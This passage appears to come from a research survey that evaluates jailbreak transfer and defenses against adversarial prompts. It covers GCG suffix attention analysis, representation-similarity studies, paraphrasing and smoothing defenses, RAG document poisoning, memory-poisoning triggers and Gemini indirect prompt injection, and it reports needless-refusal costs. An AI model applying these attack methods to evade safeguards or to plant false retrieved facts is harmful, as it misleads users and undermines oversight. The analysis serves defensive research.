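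Chat software puts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply to mark where the model's turn begins. Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, and almost all of the attacks then failed. Few failed when the researchers instead blocked attention from the suffix to the reply.

The suffix does more than use the markers to produce the agreeable opening that GCG's loss rewards. When the researchers started the reply with an agreement themselves, blocking the path to the markers still defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

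They also ran the experiment in reverse. In 300 failed attacks, they replaced the attention outputs at the marker tokens with those from a successful attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, although the prompts were unchanged.

To measure how much a suffix contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues used the fact that the attention output *Y* at the last marker token is a sum of contributions *Y*ᵢ from the tokens up to that point. The dominance of a suffix *S* is the part of that sum that comes from its tokens, measured in the direction of the total:

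$$D_S = \frac{\big(\sum_{i\in S} Y_i\big)\cdot Y}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

These scores add up to 1 across all the tokens. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of random words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and even handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers, the suffix supplied nearly all of the output and the harmful request almost none. That may be why the topic of the request mattered so little in Ball and colleagues' results, because if the last token receives very little of the request, it also receives very little of what makes the request harmful.

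Suffixes with more dominance also worked on more requests. This is a correlation, but the researchers then damped this dominance inside the model, which at least halved the attacks' success and did little harm to ordinary performance.

None of this was tested on a second model. A suffix that dominates attention in Gemma may not do so in another model, which has different weights and often different marker tokens. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) reports that Lin and colleagues (ICLR 2025) similarly trace failed transfer to suffixes that depend too closely on the source model. Such dependence would also help explain why Zou and colleagues' suffixes transferred less well late in the search.

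### Comparing the activations of two models

A suffix that relies on how its source model represents text should transfer best to models that represent text similarly. Theories of shared features predict much the same thing. Researchers can't compare two models' activations number by number, any more than they can their embeddings, so they compare how each model arranges the same set of prompts. If both models place a question about baking bread close to one about pizza dough and far from one about tax law, their arrangements of those three prompts are similar.

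Angell and colleagues used nearest neighbors for this. They gave 10,000 harmless prompts to each of 20 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters, and took the activation at the last token, 80% of the way through the layers. For each prompt they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. If *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the sets of all neighbor pairs in the two models, the similarity is

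$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G_1\cap G_2|}{|G_1\cup G_2|}$$

If two models share 60 of the 100 neighbors for every prompt, the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43. Values above 0.5 were rare. Angell and colleagues chose harmless prompts so that refusals would not affect the score.

The study applied 33 published jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 inputs. Most of the strategies rewrite the request, give it a pretext or encode it, and only a few use optimized suffixes. Each model answered each input ten times, and a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1. A jailbreak's strength is its average score on the source model. The jailbreak succeeds on the target model if its best score there is at least 0.5. Repeating the inputs was worthwhile because nearly one in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score among its ten answers.

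The researchers then used the AUROC to measure how well an input's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Angell and colleagues averaged the scores for the two directions of transfer between each pair of models, which hides any asymmetry.

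No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs also had a high one. On this evidence, similarity may be enough for transfer, but it isn't necessary. The relationship between similarity and AUROC was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, though that group contains only six models, three of which are 70-billion-parameter Llamas.

Models with the most similar activations are likely to come from the same developer and share training data and safety methods, which could instead explain why attacks transfer between them. The researchers also chose the 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, which somewhat inflates the correlation.

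In an intervention on three pairs of models from different families, raising similarity also raised transfer, so the link between them is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the intervention changed the source models in other ways too, and transfer didn't follow the similarity score step by step. The result is therefore better evidence that resembling the target helps than that this particular score captures the resemblance.

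Tan and colleagues predicted transfer from a parent model to its fine-tuned versions without comparing the models. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the parent's activations, to predict which jailbreaks would also work on a fine-tuned version. On a version of Llama2-7B that the probe hadn't seen, its accuracy was about 75% or higher from roughly the 15th layer onward. How good that is depends on how many of the tested jailbreaks transferred. If a quarter did, a probe that always predicted failure would also be right 75% of the time.

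### When similarity and transfer point in opposite directions

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, also compared similarity with transfer and found a more confusing pattern. They ran GCG on 20 open models, with 100 requests each, and tried the suffixes on the others. Their main similarity measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). It starts with a table *K* for each model, which records how alike the activations are for every pair of prompts, after centering. CKA measures how well the two tables match:

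$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_1K_2)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_1K_1)\,\operatorname{tr}(K_2K_2)}}$$

A value of 1 means the two models arrange the prompts in the same way, and a value near 0 means their arrangements have little in common.

The researchers calculated rank correlations for 13 of the models, which they sorted into a Mistral family, a Llama family and a pair of Qwen and Yi. Similarity correlated strongly with more transfer within families (ρ = +0.91), but with less transfer across families (ρ = −0.34). Three other similarity measures gave correlations with the same signs. The negative correlation fits badly with the claim that shared representations cause transfer, and it seems to contradict Angell and colleagues, who found no highly similar pair with weak transfer.

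The two studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Angell and colleagues | Wertheizer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for measuring similarity | Harmless | Harmful |
| Depth in the model | 80% | 50% |
| Similarity measure | Shared nearest neighbors | CKA and three others |
| Attacks | 33 strategies, mostly rewritten or encoded requests | GCG suffixes |
| Models | 20 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models | 13 models, mostly relatives of Mistral and Llama |
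| Outcome | How well strength on the source predicts success on the target | Success rate on the target |

The last row probably matters most, because a raw success rate depends heavily on how easy the target is to attack. Wertheizer and colleagues published the rate for almost every pair of models, and the table averages these rates by family, with both directions combined. The similarity column uses representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares how two models rank the distances between prompts.

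| Pair of models | Similarity (RSA) | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the Mistral family | 0.80 to 1.00 | 48% |
| Two from the Llama family | 0.74 to 0.93 | 8% |
| One Mistral, one Llama | 0.08 to 0.14 | 26% |
| One Mistral, one Qwen or Yi | 0.11 to 0.14 | 29% |
| One Llama, one Qwen or Yi | 0.72 to 0.84 | 8% |

Mistral-family models are easier targets than Llama-family models, and the source of the suffix made little difference. Mistral-family targets complied 48% of the time with suffixes from their own family and 43% of the time with suffixes from the Llama family. For Llama-family targets the figures were 8% and 9%.

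This is enough to produce a negative correlation across families and a positive one within them. Across families, the least similar pairs all include a Mistral model, which is an easy target, while both models in the most similar pairs are hard targets, so transfer appears to fall as similarity rises. Within families, every Mistral pair had more transfer than every Llama pair. If every Mistral pair also had higher CKA than every Llama pair, as the published ranges suggest, the rank correlation would be about 0.75 even if similarity made no difference to transfer inside either family.

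Some of the remaining correlation may be real. Starling and OpenChat, two relatives of Mistral, have almost identical activations, and suffixes found on one worked on the other 73% and 78% of the time, as often as suffixes found on the target itself. But the +0.91 also depends on leaving out one model, Hermes-2. Wertheizer and colleagues excluded it because its suffixes worked well on its relatives but its relatives' suffixes worked badly on it, so they based the exclusion on transfer success, the outcome under study. With Hermes-2 included, the correlation is +0.78.

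Success rates without a suffix would make these results much easier to interpret. NeuralChat, another Mistral relative, complied 60% to 82% of the time whichever model the suffix came from, so it might well have answered many of the requests without one. In a separate test on Mistral, suffixes worked on new requests 30% of the time after only 10 search steps and 36% of the time after 500. Either the search finds something useful within the first few steps, or much of that 30% would have occurred without it.

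An AUROC avoids most of this problem. It measures only whether the inputs that worked on a target were the stronger ones on the source, so frequent compliance by a target doesn't in itself raise the score. Both studies could therefore be right about their own measurements.

The choice of prompts may also contribute to the negative correlation. Two models with strong safety training might represent harmful requests alike because they refuse nearly all of them, and such a pair would show high similarity but little transfer. Angell and colleagues avoided this by using harmless prompts. Calculating excess success rates or an AUROC for the suffixes of Wertheizer and colleagues would show how much of the negative correlation remains after controlling for how easy the target is to attack.

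### A defense that pushes representations apart

AnchorRep is a defense based on the idea that similarity causes transfer. Wertheizer and colleagues train LoRA weights to make a model's activations on harmful prompts less like those of a second, frozen model called the anchor. They used Qwen-1.5-7B as the anchor to defend Mistral-7B. Training needs 30 harmful prompts and no attack examples.

Repulsion alone garbled the model's answers to harmless prompts, so the researchers added other terms to the training loss. One pulls harmful prompts toward the refusal direction. Two more keep the activations and outputs for harmless prompts close to the original model's. For models that refuse poorly, an optional last term trains them on sample refusals.

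They tested each defended model on 2,000 GCG attacks from the 20 source models. On Mistral, the success rate fell from 36% to 1.1%. On the other four models, it was already low, between 1.1% and 2.9%, and fell below 1%. On HarmBench, a second set of requests, the rate fell from 11.8% to 2.0% on Mistral but rose from 5.4% to 6.4% on Qwen-1.5-14B.

These rates come from an automatic judge and a check by hand. The judge filters out gibberish before a model called WildGuard classifies the replies, because WildGuard alone had labeled 71 of 100 garbled replies unsafe. The check by hand was also needed because the defended models often gave fluent answers with no usable content, such as a description of an imaginary device. Wertheizer and colleagues counted these as failed attacks, and they checked the undefended models' replies in the same way for the comparison above.

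A model can resist every attack by refusing everything or by producing nonsense, so the researchers also measured what the defense costs:

- **Garbled answers.** None of the five defended models garbled its answers to 1,320 harmless questions that sound harmful. Circuit Breakers, an older defense that also alters activations, cut transfer to Mistral about as well but garbled 22% of these answers, and 77% on Llama-3.
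- **Needless refusals.** On the same questions, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 22.1% to 26.2%. The largest increase for any of the models was about 6 points. On another set of harmless questions, though, Vicuna refused 12.8 points more often than before.
- **General ability.** Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell by at most 1.5 points. Scores for conversation, on a ten-point scale, fell by at most 0.09.

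The defense is an intervention, but it changes several things at once. With the repulsion removed and the other terms kept, transfer to Mistral still fell to 0%, but needless refusals rose by 32 points instead of the 4 seen with it. So the repulsion seems to limit needless refusals, and the other terms can stop transfer without it.

The similarity scores from the same experiment are stronger evidence of this. On harmful prompts without a suffix, repulsion lowered Mistral's similarity to the anchor from 0.58 to 0.28. On harmful prompts with a GCG suffix, where repulsion should have mattered most because these are the inputs an attacker would send, it lowered similarity only from 0.36 to 0.35.

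Pushing Mistral away from Qwen, the anchor model, also stopped suffixes from the other 19 source models. Even using an unaltered copy of Mistral as the anchor worked to some extent. The training therefore seems to change how the model treats harmful requests in general, not just how similar it is to one other model.

Wertheizer and colleagues also attacked the defended models directly, with full access to the new weights. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite a request repeatedly until it works. The last attack in the table changes the embeddings, which someone who can only type text cannot do. Each entry gives the attack's success rate before and after the defense.

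| Attack | Mistral | Vicuna | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 76% → 40% | 86% → 54% | 54% → 42% |
| AutoDAN | 76% → 2% | 48% → 10% | 76% → 64% |
| PAIR | 76% → 66% | 54% → 40% | 48% → 38% |
| TAP | 58% → 58% | 70% → 56% | 48% → 48% |
| Changed embeddings | 82% → 40% | 94% → 88% | 60% → 52% |

Suffixes from other models almost never worked on the defended Mistral, but a new GCG search on it succeeded 40% of the time. The defense evidently blocks nearly all of these suffixes but leaves the weakness that lets GCG find new ones.

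TAP worked as well as before on Mistral and Phi-3. Wertheizer and colleagues suggest that attacks which change a request's meaning needn't pass through the part of the representation that the defense alters. That explanation fits the results for TAP, and for PAIR on Mistral. But AutoDAN also produces readable text, and on Mistral it had the largest drop of all, so an attack's readability is a poor guide to whether this defense will stop it.

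## Experiments on which perturbations survive paraphrasing

Most paraphrasing tests follow the design of *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which used GCG to find 20-token suffixes that worked on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, and added them to harmful requests. GPT-3.5 then paraphrased each input, including the suffix, before the target model received it. All of these models are now several generations old, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison with requests that had no suffix is still useful.

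| Target | With suffix | With suffix, then paraphrased | No suffix | Excess before paraphrasing | Excess after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% | 74 points | 0 points |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% | 65 points | 2 points |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% | 1 point | −7 points |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. On Vicuna, it also never turned a failed attack into a successful one.

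Alpaca answered 95% of the harmful requests without a suffix and 96% with one, so paraphrasing had almost nothing to remove. The 88% success rate after paraphrasing is therefore little evidence that the defense failed. The rate fell to 88% because GPT-3.5 sometimes recognized that a request was harmful and returned an apology instead of a paraphrase, so Alpaca never received the request. GPT-3.5 presumably refused some of the inputs meant for Vicuna and Guanaco too, which would make paraphrasing look slightly more effective on those models than it was.

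In the examples the researchers print, GPT-3.5 reworded the request and left out the suffix. A meaningless string has no paraphrase, so a paraphraser can only copy it, drop it or replace it. These results therefore show that GPT-3.5 usually dropped the suffix, but not how a damaged suffix would have performed. Ball and colleagues' rewordings don't show that either, because they changed only the request and kept the suffix intact.

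### Keeping the characters and changing the tokens

The same researchers also tried a milder change called retokenization, which alters the tokens but not the text. Many tokenizers start with small pieces of text and merge neighbors that often occur together. The researchers skipped a random share of these merges, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". The table shows the results of skipping 40% of the merges.

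| Target | Tokenization | With suffix | No suffix | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Normal | 79% | 6% | 73 points |
| Vicuna-7B | Broken up | 52% | 11% | 41 points |
| Guanaco-7B | Normal | 95% | 31% | 64 points |
| Guanaco-7B | Broken up | 52% | 33% | 19 points |
| Falcon-7B | Normal | 70% | 78% | −8 points |
| Falcon-7B | Broken up | 78% | 73% | 5 points |

The suffixes kept 56% of their excess success on Vicuna and 30% on Guanaco, which is a lot for strings whose effect supposedly depends on exact tokens. Some of the remaining success may come from tokens that stayed whole, since 60% of the merges still took place. Skipping more merges didn't improve the defense on these two models. The Falcon rows are as uninformative as the Alpaca rows, because the researchers hadn't searched for suffixes on Falcon, and with normal tokenization the suffix made Falcon slightly less likely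 to comply.

Breaking up the tokens also made Vicuna comply with more of the plain harmful requests, 11% instead of 6%. The researchers suggest that models learn to refuse from normally tokenized text and refuse less reliably when the tokens are unusual. If so, changing the input can weaken both the attack and the model's safety training.

### Random edits and majority votes

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of an input and randomly changes a small share of the characters in each. The target model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are jailbreaks. If more than half are jailbreaks, the system returns one of them. Otherwise, it returns one of the other answers. For some kinds of edit, changing 10% of a GCG suffix's characters cut its success rate on Vicuna and Llama 2 to below 1%.

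The SmoothLLM paper assumes that a suffix is *k*-unstable, which means that it fails if at least *k* of its characters have changed and works otherwise. SmoothLLM can't locate the suffix, so it makes random edits across the whole input. If a 100-character request is followed by a 100-character suffix, about 10 of every 20 edits will land in the suffix. With 20 edits, the chance of breaking the suffix in any one copy is over 99% if *k* is 5, but under 2% if *k* is 15.

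Let α be the chance that the attack fails on one copy. With *N* copies, the chance that the defense works is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies and α = 0.8, voting defeats the attack about 99% of the time. With α = 0.2, it succeeds only about 3% of the time, well below the 20% for a single edited copy. Voting therefore helps only if the edits defeat the attack more often than not.

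Real suffixes don't have such a sharp breaking point, because some edited versions still work by luck. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces the fixed threshold with a probability based on how fragile suffixes are in practice. This makes the guarantee more believable but doesn't extend it to attacks that have no fragile part.

Random edits also make an ordinary question harder to read. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps the copies and the vote but replaces the random edits with changes meant to preserve the meaning, such as paraphrasing, summarizing, translating or swapping synonyms. This is close to running several paraphrasing tests at once and taking the majority result.

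In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024), backtranslation means inferring a prompt from a model's answer, not translating through a second language. The target model first answers the original input. Another model receives only the answer and infers a prompt that could have led to it. If the target refuses the inferred prompt, the system refuses the original one too. None of the attacker's wording reaches this second check, whereas a paraphraser receives the attacker's text and may copy parts of it. In principle, the defense works against a pretext as well as a suffix, provided the answer reveals what the user wanted. If a harmful answer is written as a story, the second model might infer a harmless request for a story.

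### Jailbreaks with no suffix to remove

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested SmoothLLM, semantic smoothing and four other defenses on jailbreaks that read as ordinary language. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including role-plays, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. They used six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The attackers hadn't designed the prompts to get past any of these defenses.

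With semantic smoothing, the average attack success rate was 16.00%, 2.67 percentage points higher than with no defense. It rose from 24% to 32% on Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% on IBM's Granite. With about 100 prompts, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, so the result is weak evidence that smoothing helps attackers, but better evidence that it doesn't protect much against this kind of jailbreak.

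The random character edits used by SmoothLLM also raised the attack success rate. This fits the retokenization results, in which Vicuna became less likely to refuse when the tokens in its input were broken up. Such edits could help the attacker if they leave the request understandable but make it look less like the requests the model learned to refuse.

Another defense, Erase-and-Check, deletes tokens from the end of the input and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. Its performance was identical however many tokens it deleted. Pratap and colleagues define semantic jailbreaks as fluent prompts that still work after any short part is removed, so this result nearly follows from the definition. The definition doesn't imply that semantic smoothing would fail, because a summary could have dropped the persona or the fictional setting and exposed the request.

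*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested semantic smoothing on models that read both images and text, using attacks that disguise a harmful request by encoding it. Smoothing by summarizing left the attack success rate at 81% with five copies and 83% with ten. These rates are for a whole suite of attacks together, so each attack on its own may succeed much less often. Doubling the number of copies made no significant difference, as one would expect from the voting formula if the attacks survive most summaries.

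### Obscure wording

Some jailbreaks depend on style. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings*, combined harmful requests with standard jailbreak instructions, such as telling the model not to apologize, and had GPT-4 rewrite the result in rare and old-fashioned words. The meaning stays much the same, and many obscure wordings could work, but a paraphraser that writes in plain English will undo the change.

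They paraphrased these prompts with ChatGPT or GPT-4 before sending them to seven targets.

| Target | Original prompt | Paraphrased by ChatGPT | Paraphrased by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 69% | 74% |
| Llama2-7B | 84% | 40% | 31% |
| Llama2-70B | 75% | 24% | 28% |
| Llama3-8B | 52% | 15% | 13% |
| Llama3-70B | 22% | 27% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 86% | 53% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 29% | 30% | 18% |

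Paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate by about two thirds on Llama2-70B and about a third on Vicuna. Huang and colleagues write that success fell on every model, but with ChatGPT as the paraphraser it rose slightly on Llama3-70B and GPT-4. They attribute the drops to the paraphrases being less obscure. The paraphraser may also have softened or dropped the standard jailbreak instructions, which would lower the success rate even if obscurity had no effect. Testing the same instructions in plain English, with and without paraphrasing, would distinguish the two explanations.

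The paper is also inconsistent about the paraphrasing instruction. In one place it is an ordinary instruction to paraphrase, and in another it is an instruction to make the sentence more obscure, which would strengthen the style that paraphrasing is supposed to remove. Huang and colleagues' explanation makes sense only if they used the ordinary instruction.

### False documents in a retrieval system

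Many AI systems answer a question by searching a collection of documents and giving the best matches to a language model. An attacker can exploit this by planting a document that contains a false claim. For the attack to succeed, the system has to retrieve the planted document, and the model has to base its answer on it rather than on the correct documents retrieved with it.

*MIRAGE* (Chen, He et al., 2026) presents an attack that does this without access to the system or its users' questions. A language model predicts what various kinds of users might ask, works those questions into a false document, and revises the text using feedback from substitute models. The researchers ran 1,000 trials on a collection of biomedical articles, planting one document in each trial. The system gave the top five documents to GPT-4o mini.

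They also tested older attacks, four of which appear in the table. PoisonedRAG-B puts expected questions at the front of the document, and another attack inserts an instruction to the model. CorpusPoisoning adds tokens chosen with gradients to make the document rank highly. The fourth attack is an adaptation of GCG. They used GPT-4o mini for all the paraphrasing.

| Attack | Document retrieved | Success with no defense | Question paraphrased | Document paraphrased |
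|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 75.70% | 78.34% | 75.10% | 74.37% |
| PoisonedRAG-B | 69.60% | 56.32% | 55.01% | 56.18% |
| Inserted instruction | 59.60% | 38.93% | 37.31% | 39.26% |
| CorpusPoisoning | 66.00% | 37.58% | 31.55% | 45.61% |
| GCG | 0.00% | – | – | – |

The success rates appear to cover only trials in which the system retrieved the planted document, since MIRAGE's 78.34% is higher than its retrieval rate. Over all 1,000 trials, MIRAGE misled the system about 59% of the time with no defense and about 56% with either kind of paraphrasing.

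The GCG row provides no evidence about whether paraphrasing stops optimized strings, because the system never retrieved a GCG document even without paraphrasing. GCG searches for strings that change a model's reply, and such strings have no obvious reason to make a document match a question about biology.

CorpusPoisoning is a better test of an optimized string, and paraphrasing the document made the attack more successful. Out of 660 retrieved documents, the number that misled the model rose from about 248 to about 301. This is probably because Chen and colleagues paraphrased the documents after retrieval, when the added tokens had already helped get them retrieved. The tokens were no longer needed and may even have made the model less likely to accept the false claim, so the paraphraser could have helped the attack by turning a garbled document into a clean statement of that claim. Paraphrasing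 every document before adding it to the collection would probably have removed the tokens before they could affect the ranking.

MIRAGE survives because its effect comes from a false claim, which a good paraphrase keeps. Much of its success also doesn't depend on optimization. When the researchers planted a basic version with none of MIRAGE's refinements, it still misled the model in 51.06% of the trials where the system retrieved it. With the refinements, the rate was about 27 points higher, although the two rates cover different sets of trials. Document paraphrasing lowered the full attack's rate by 4 points, which is small compared with the whole rate but about a seventh of what the refinements added. The researchers didn't paraphrase the basic version, so we can't tell whether the loss came from the refinements.

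### Spam and hate speech rewritten by language models

In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite existing spam, hateful or toxic comments and false news claims so that a classifier would mislabel them. In their main attack, Dynamic Deceptor, one model explains why the classifier gave the correct label, another turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth checks that the meaning is similar enough. The process can repeat up to eight times. Another attack, Static Deceptor, uses fewer resources and gives one model fixed instructions and feedback.

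The researchers attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which acted as classifiers. After a successful attack, they paraphrased the text and classified it again. The table shows how often paraphrasing defeated the attack.

| Task | GPT-4o, Dynamic | GPT-4o, Static | Llama-3-70B, Dynamic | Llama-3-70B, Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 21.6% | 40.0% | 16.4% | 21.1% |
| Spam, second dataset | 25.2% | 27.0% | 18.7% | 14.3% |
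| Hate speech | 2.2% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Toxic comments | 1.4% | 7.9% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Fake news | 10.0% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Paraphrasing stopped 14% to 40% of the attacks on spam filters and at most 10% of the others. The 40% seems to be based on only 25 successful attacks. These perturbations evidently survive paraphrasing much better than GCG suffixes do, but the figures for hate speech and toxic comments probably overstate their robustness.

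One reason is that paraphrasing softens hateful text. Sultana and colleagues point out that language models tend to avoid producing hateful language even when they are only rewording it. If the paraphrase of an insult is no longer insulting, "not hateful" is the right label, yet the test counts the attack as having survived. Paraphrasing the unperturbed messages would show how often this happens. If the classifier labeled 30% of those paraphrases "not hateful", for example, paraphrasing alone would be enough to get those messages past it.

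The attacks may also have changed the correct labels of some texts. Reading the altered texts, the researchers found that hateful and toxic ones were often less aggressive than the originals. Some spam messages had lost their links and phone numbers, and some false news claims had become parts of fictional scenarios. Such a text isn't adversarial if its new label is correct, and a paraphrase that preserves its meaning should get the same label.

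They also tested an older prompt injection called CombinedAttack, which tries to override the classifier's instructions and includes a fake answer to the task. On Llama-3-70B, paraphrasing stopped 88.5% of these attacks on the second spam dataset and 9.0% on hate speech. Readable attacks therefore don't all survive equally well. The inserted instruction in the retrieval test survived, but a paraphraser can treat an instruction as part of the text, leave it out as irrelevant, or follow it. Paraphrasing can also easily move the fake answer, whose effect may depend on its position in the input.

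### A trigger that looks like a name

Some AI agents store facts from one conversation in a long-term memory and look them up in later conversations. An attacker can try to plant a false fact with a trigger, a short string that makes the agent retrieve that fact when the string appears in a later question. Many memory systems summarize or reword what they store, so the trigger has to survive this rewriting for the attack to work.

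In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) optimized a trigger to resemble a name and placed it in a sentence that connected it to a false fact. For comparison, they attached the same trigger to the fact without a connecting sentence. They also tested MINJA, an older attack that plants handwritten chains of reasoning. In the paraphrasing test, a language model reworded the memories before storage and the questions before retrieval.

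| Paraphraser | MemPoison | Same trigger, no connecting sentence | MINJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 87% | 0% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77% | 0% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 77% | 0% | 27% |

The middle column, like the GCG row in the retrieval test, needs checking for whether the attack worked before paraphrasing. The paper doesn't name the memory system behind these figures, and the unconnected trigger never worked on two of the three memory systems in the paper's main experiment. But the trigger succeeded up to 59% of the time in a separate test of a filter for odd-looking text. If both tests used the same setup, as seems likely, paraphrasing did stop it. MINJA reached at most 36% in the filter test, so paraphrasing reduced its success only a little.

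This trigger shows that a token-level perturbation can survive paraphrasing. It came from a search over tokens, and its effect depends on the same string appearing in both the memory and the question. It survives because it resembles a name, and paraphrasers usually copy names. When Wang and colleagues left name resemblance out of the search, the attack's success rate on one memory system fell from 95% to 68% for a personal assistant and from 94% to 36% for a medical one. In these tests, the system rewrote memories as it ordinarily does, with no added defense.

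The unconnected version contained the same trigger, so looking like a name wasn't enough for the trigger to survive paraphrasing. The surrounding sentence also has to make the name relevant. According to Wang and colleagues, memory systems often discard an unconnected trigger as noise or store it separately from the false fact. The trigger also worked with many retrieval models that the search hadn't used, though less well with some, so it can survive both paraphrasing and a change of model.

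### When the paraphraser does something else

Refusals like GPT-3.5's can distort the result of a paraphrasing test. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) has a related problem. If the paraphraser returns an error or an empty text, the system sends a fixed refusal and never queries the target. In an experiment on whether a perturbation survives, this rule counts the paraphraser's failures as failures of the perturbation, though it is sensible for a product because it fails safely.

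Paraphrasers sometimes answer a request instead of rewording it. In *Baseline Defenses*, GPT-3.5 occasionally did this with harmless instructions, and Vicuna, given the answer as its input, thanked the user for the information. If the paraphraser answered a harmful request, the target model might repeat or expand on an answer it would have refused to write. A judge might count this as a successful attack, but it wouldn't show that the perturbation had worked on the target.

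Length limits can also affect whether an attack survives. The same experiment capped each paraphrase at 100 tokens, so a paraphrase that was too long would lose its end first, which is where an optimized suffix sits. The cap probably had little effect on one-sentence requests, but it could cut the request itself out of a long role-play, and the attack would then fail for a reason unrelated to its wording.

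A paraphrase can also change the task. If a math problem asks for a number that is "at least 12" and the paraphrase asks for one that is "more than 12", the target may solve the new problem correctly and still give the wrong answer to the old one. Paraphrasing a jailbreak can make the request vaguer, so that it gets a harmless answer. A judge who compares the reply with the original request would count the attack as failed, but string matching would count it as a success because the target didn't refuse.

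Researchers can detect most of these problems by measuring four success rates, with and without the perturbation, before and after paraphrasing. Suppose a suffix raises success from 10% to 60%, and after paraphrasing the rates are 4% without the suffix and 12% with it. The excess has fallen from 50 points to 8, so 16% of the effect has survived. Comparing the 12% with the original 10% would suggest that only 2 points remained. *Baseline Defenses* gives no rate for paraphrased requests without a suffix in its table of paraphrasing results, so the remaining excess of 0 points on Vicuna and 2 on Guanaco could be slightly too low. The paper does report all four rates for its retokenization test.

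### What paraphrasing costs

Defenses against adversarial prompts can also worsen answers to harmless ones. In *Baseline Defenses*, paraphrasing harmless instructions lowered scores on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, by around 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. The researchers suspect that part of the loss occurred because the paraphraser answered some instructions instead of rephrasing them. They expect larger losses when a prompt contains worked examples, which a paraphrase could easily garble. Retokenization also lowered Vicuna's win rate in AlpacaEval comparisons from 54.4% to 47.6%, and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%.

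Even with a better paraphraser, paraphrasing may still reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. When the newer models did the paraphrasing in the memory test, agents attacked with MemPoison answered 76% to 82% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 84% to 96% in the main experiments, which used no paraphrasing. The defense reworded both the memories and the questions, so an error in either could spoil an answer.

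Voting requires more computation because the target has to answer every copy. Robey and colleagues describe the effect of SmoothLLM on ordinary answers as modest but not negligible. Semantic smoothing had one small advantage in *Blind, Not Weak*. The system refused 24% of harmless requests, just under the study's floor of 26%, because summarizing made some borderline requests sound more innocent.

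Paraphrasing only suspicious inputs, as *Baseline Defenses* recommends, would reduce the loss on ordinary instructions. The paper tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The filter caught virtually all of the GCG suffixes and flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions. If paraphrasing those instructions caused the usual 10% to 15% loss, the average loss over all instructions would be under 1%. But perplexity filters seldom flag fluent attacks. In tests by Sultana and colleagues, a filter set to flag 1% of normal texts missed 91% to 100% of Dynamic Deceptor's inputs. Paraphrasing would have stopped few of those inputs anyway, except for some of the spam.

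## Adaptive tests in which attackers expect or use paraphrasing

Most of the perturbations in those paraphrasing tests came from searches on models without a paraphraser. An attacker who knows about the paraphraser can search for a perturbation that still works after paraphrasing. An attack designed with knowledge of the defense is called adaptive. Testing only fixed perturbations can overstate how well a defense works, because an attacker may find others that succeed. AnchorRep, for example, blocked nearly all suffixes from other models but far fewer of those from new searches on the defended model.

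*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes a case where a fixed test would have misled the developers. Google had trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore instructions hidden in emails and other retrieved material. In a set of 1,799 prompts, injections designed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers then searched for new injections against Gemini 2.5 itself. The best attack extracted a simulated user's passport number in 94.6% of tests with a calendar and 53.6% of tests with email, compared with almost 100% for both on Gemini 2.0. The 1,799 prompts covered other tasks, so the 18% isn't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

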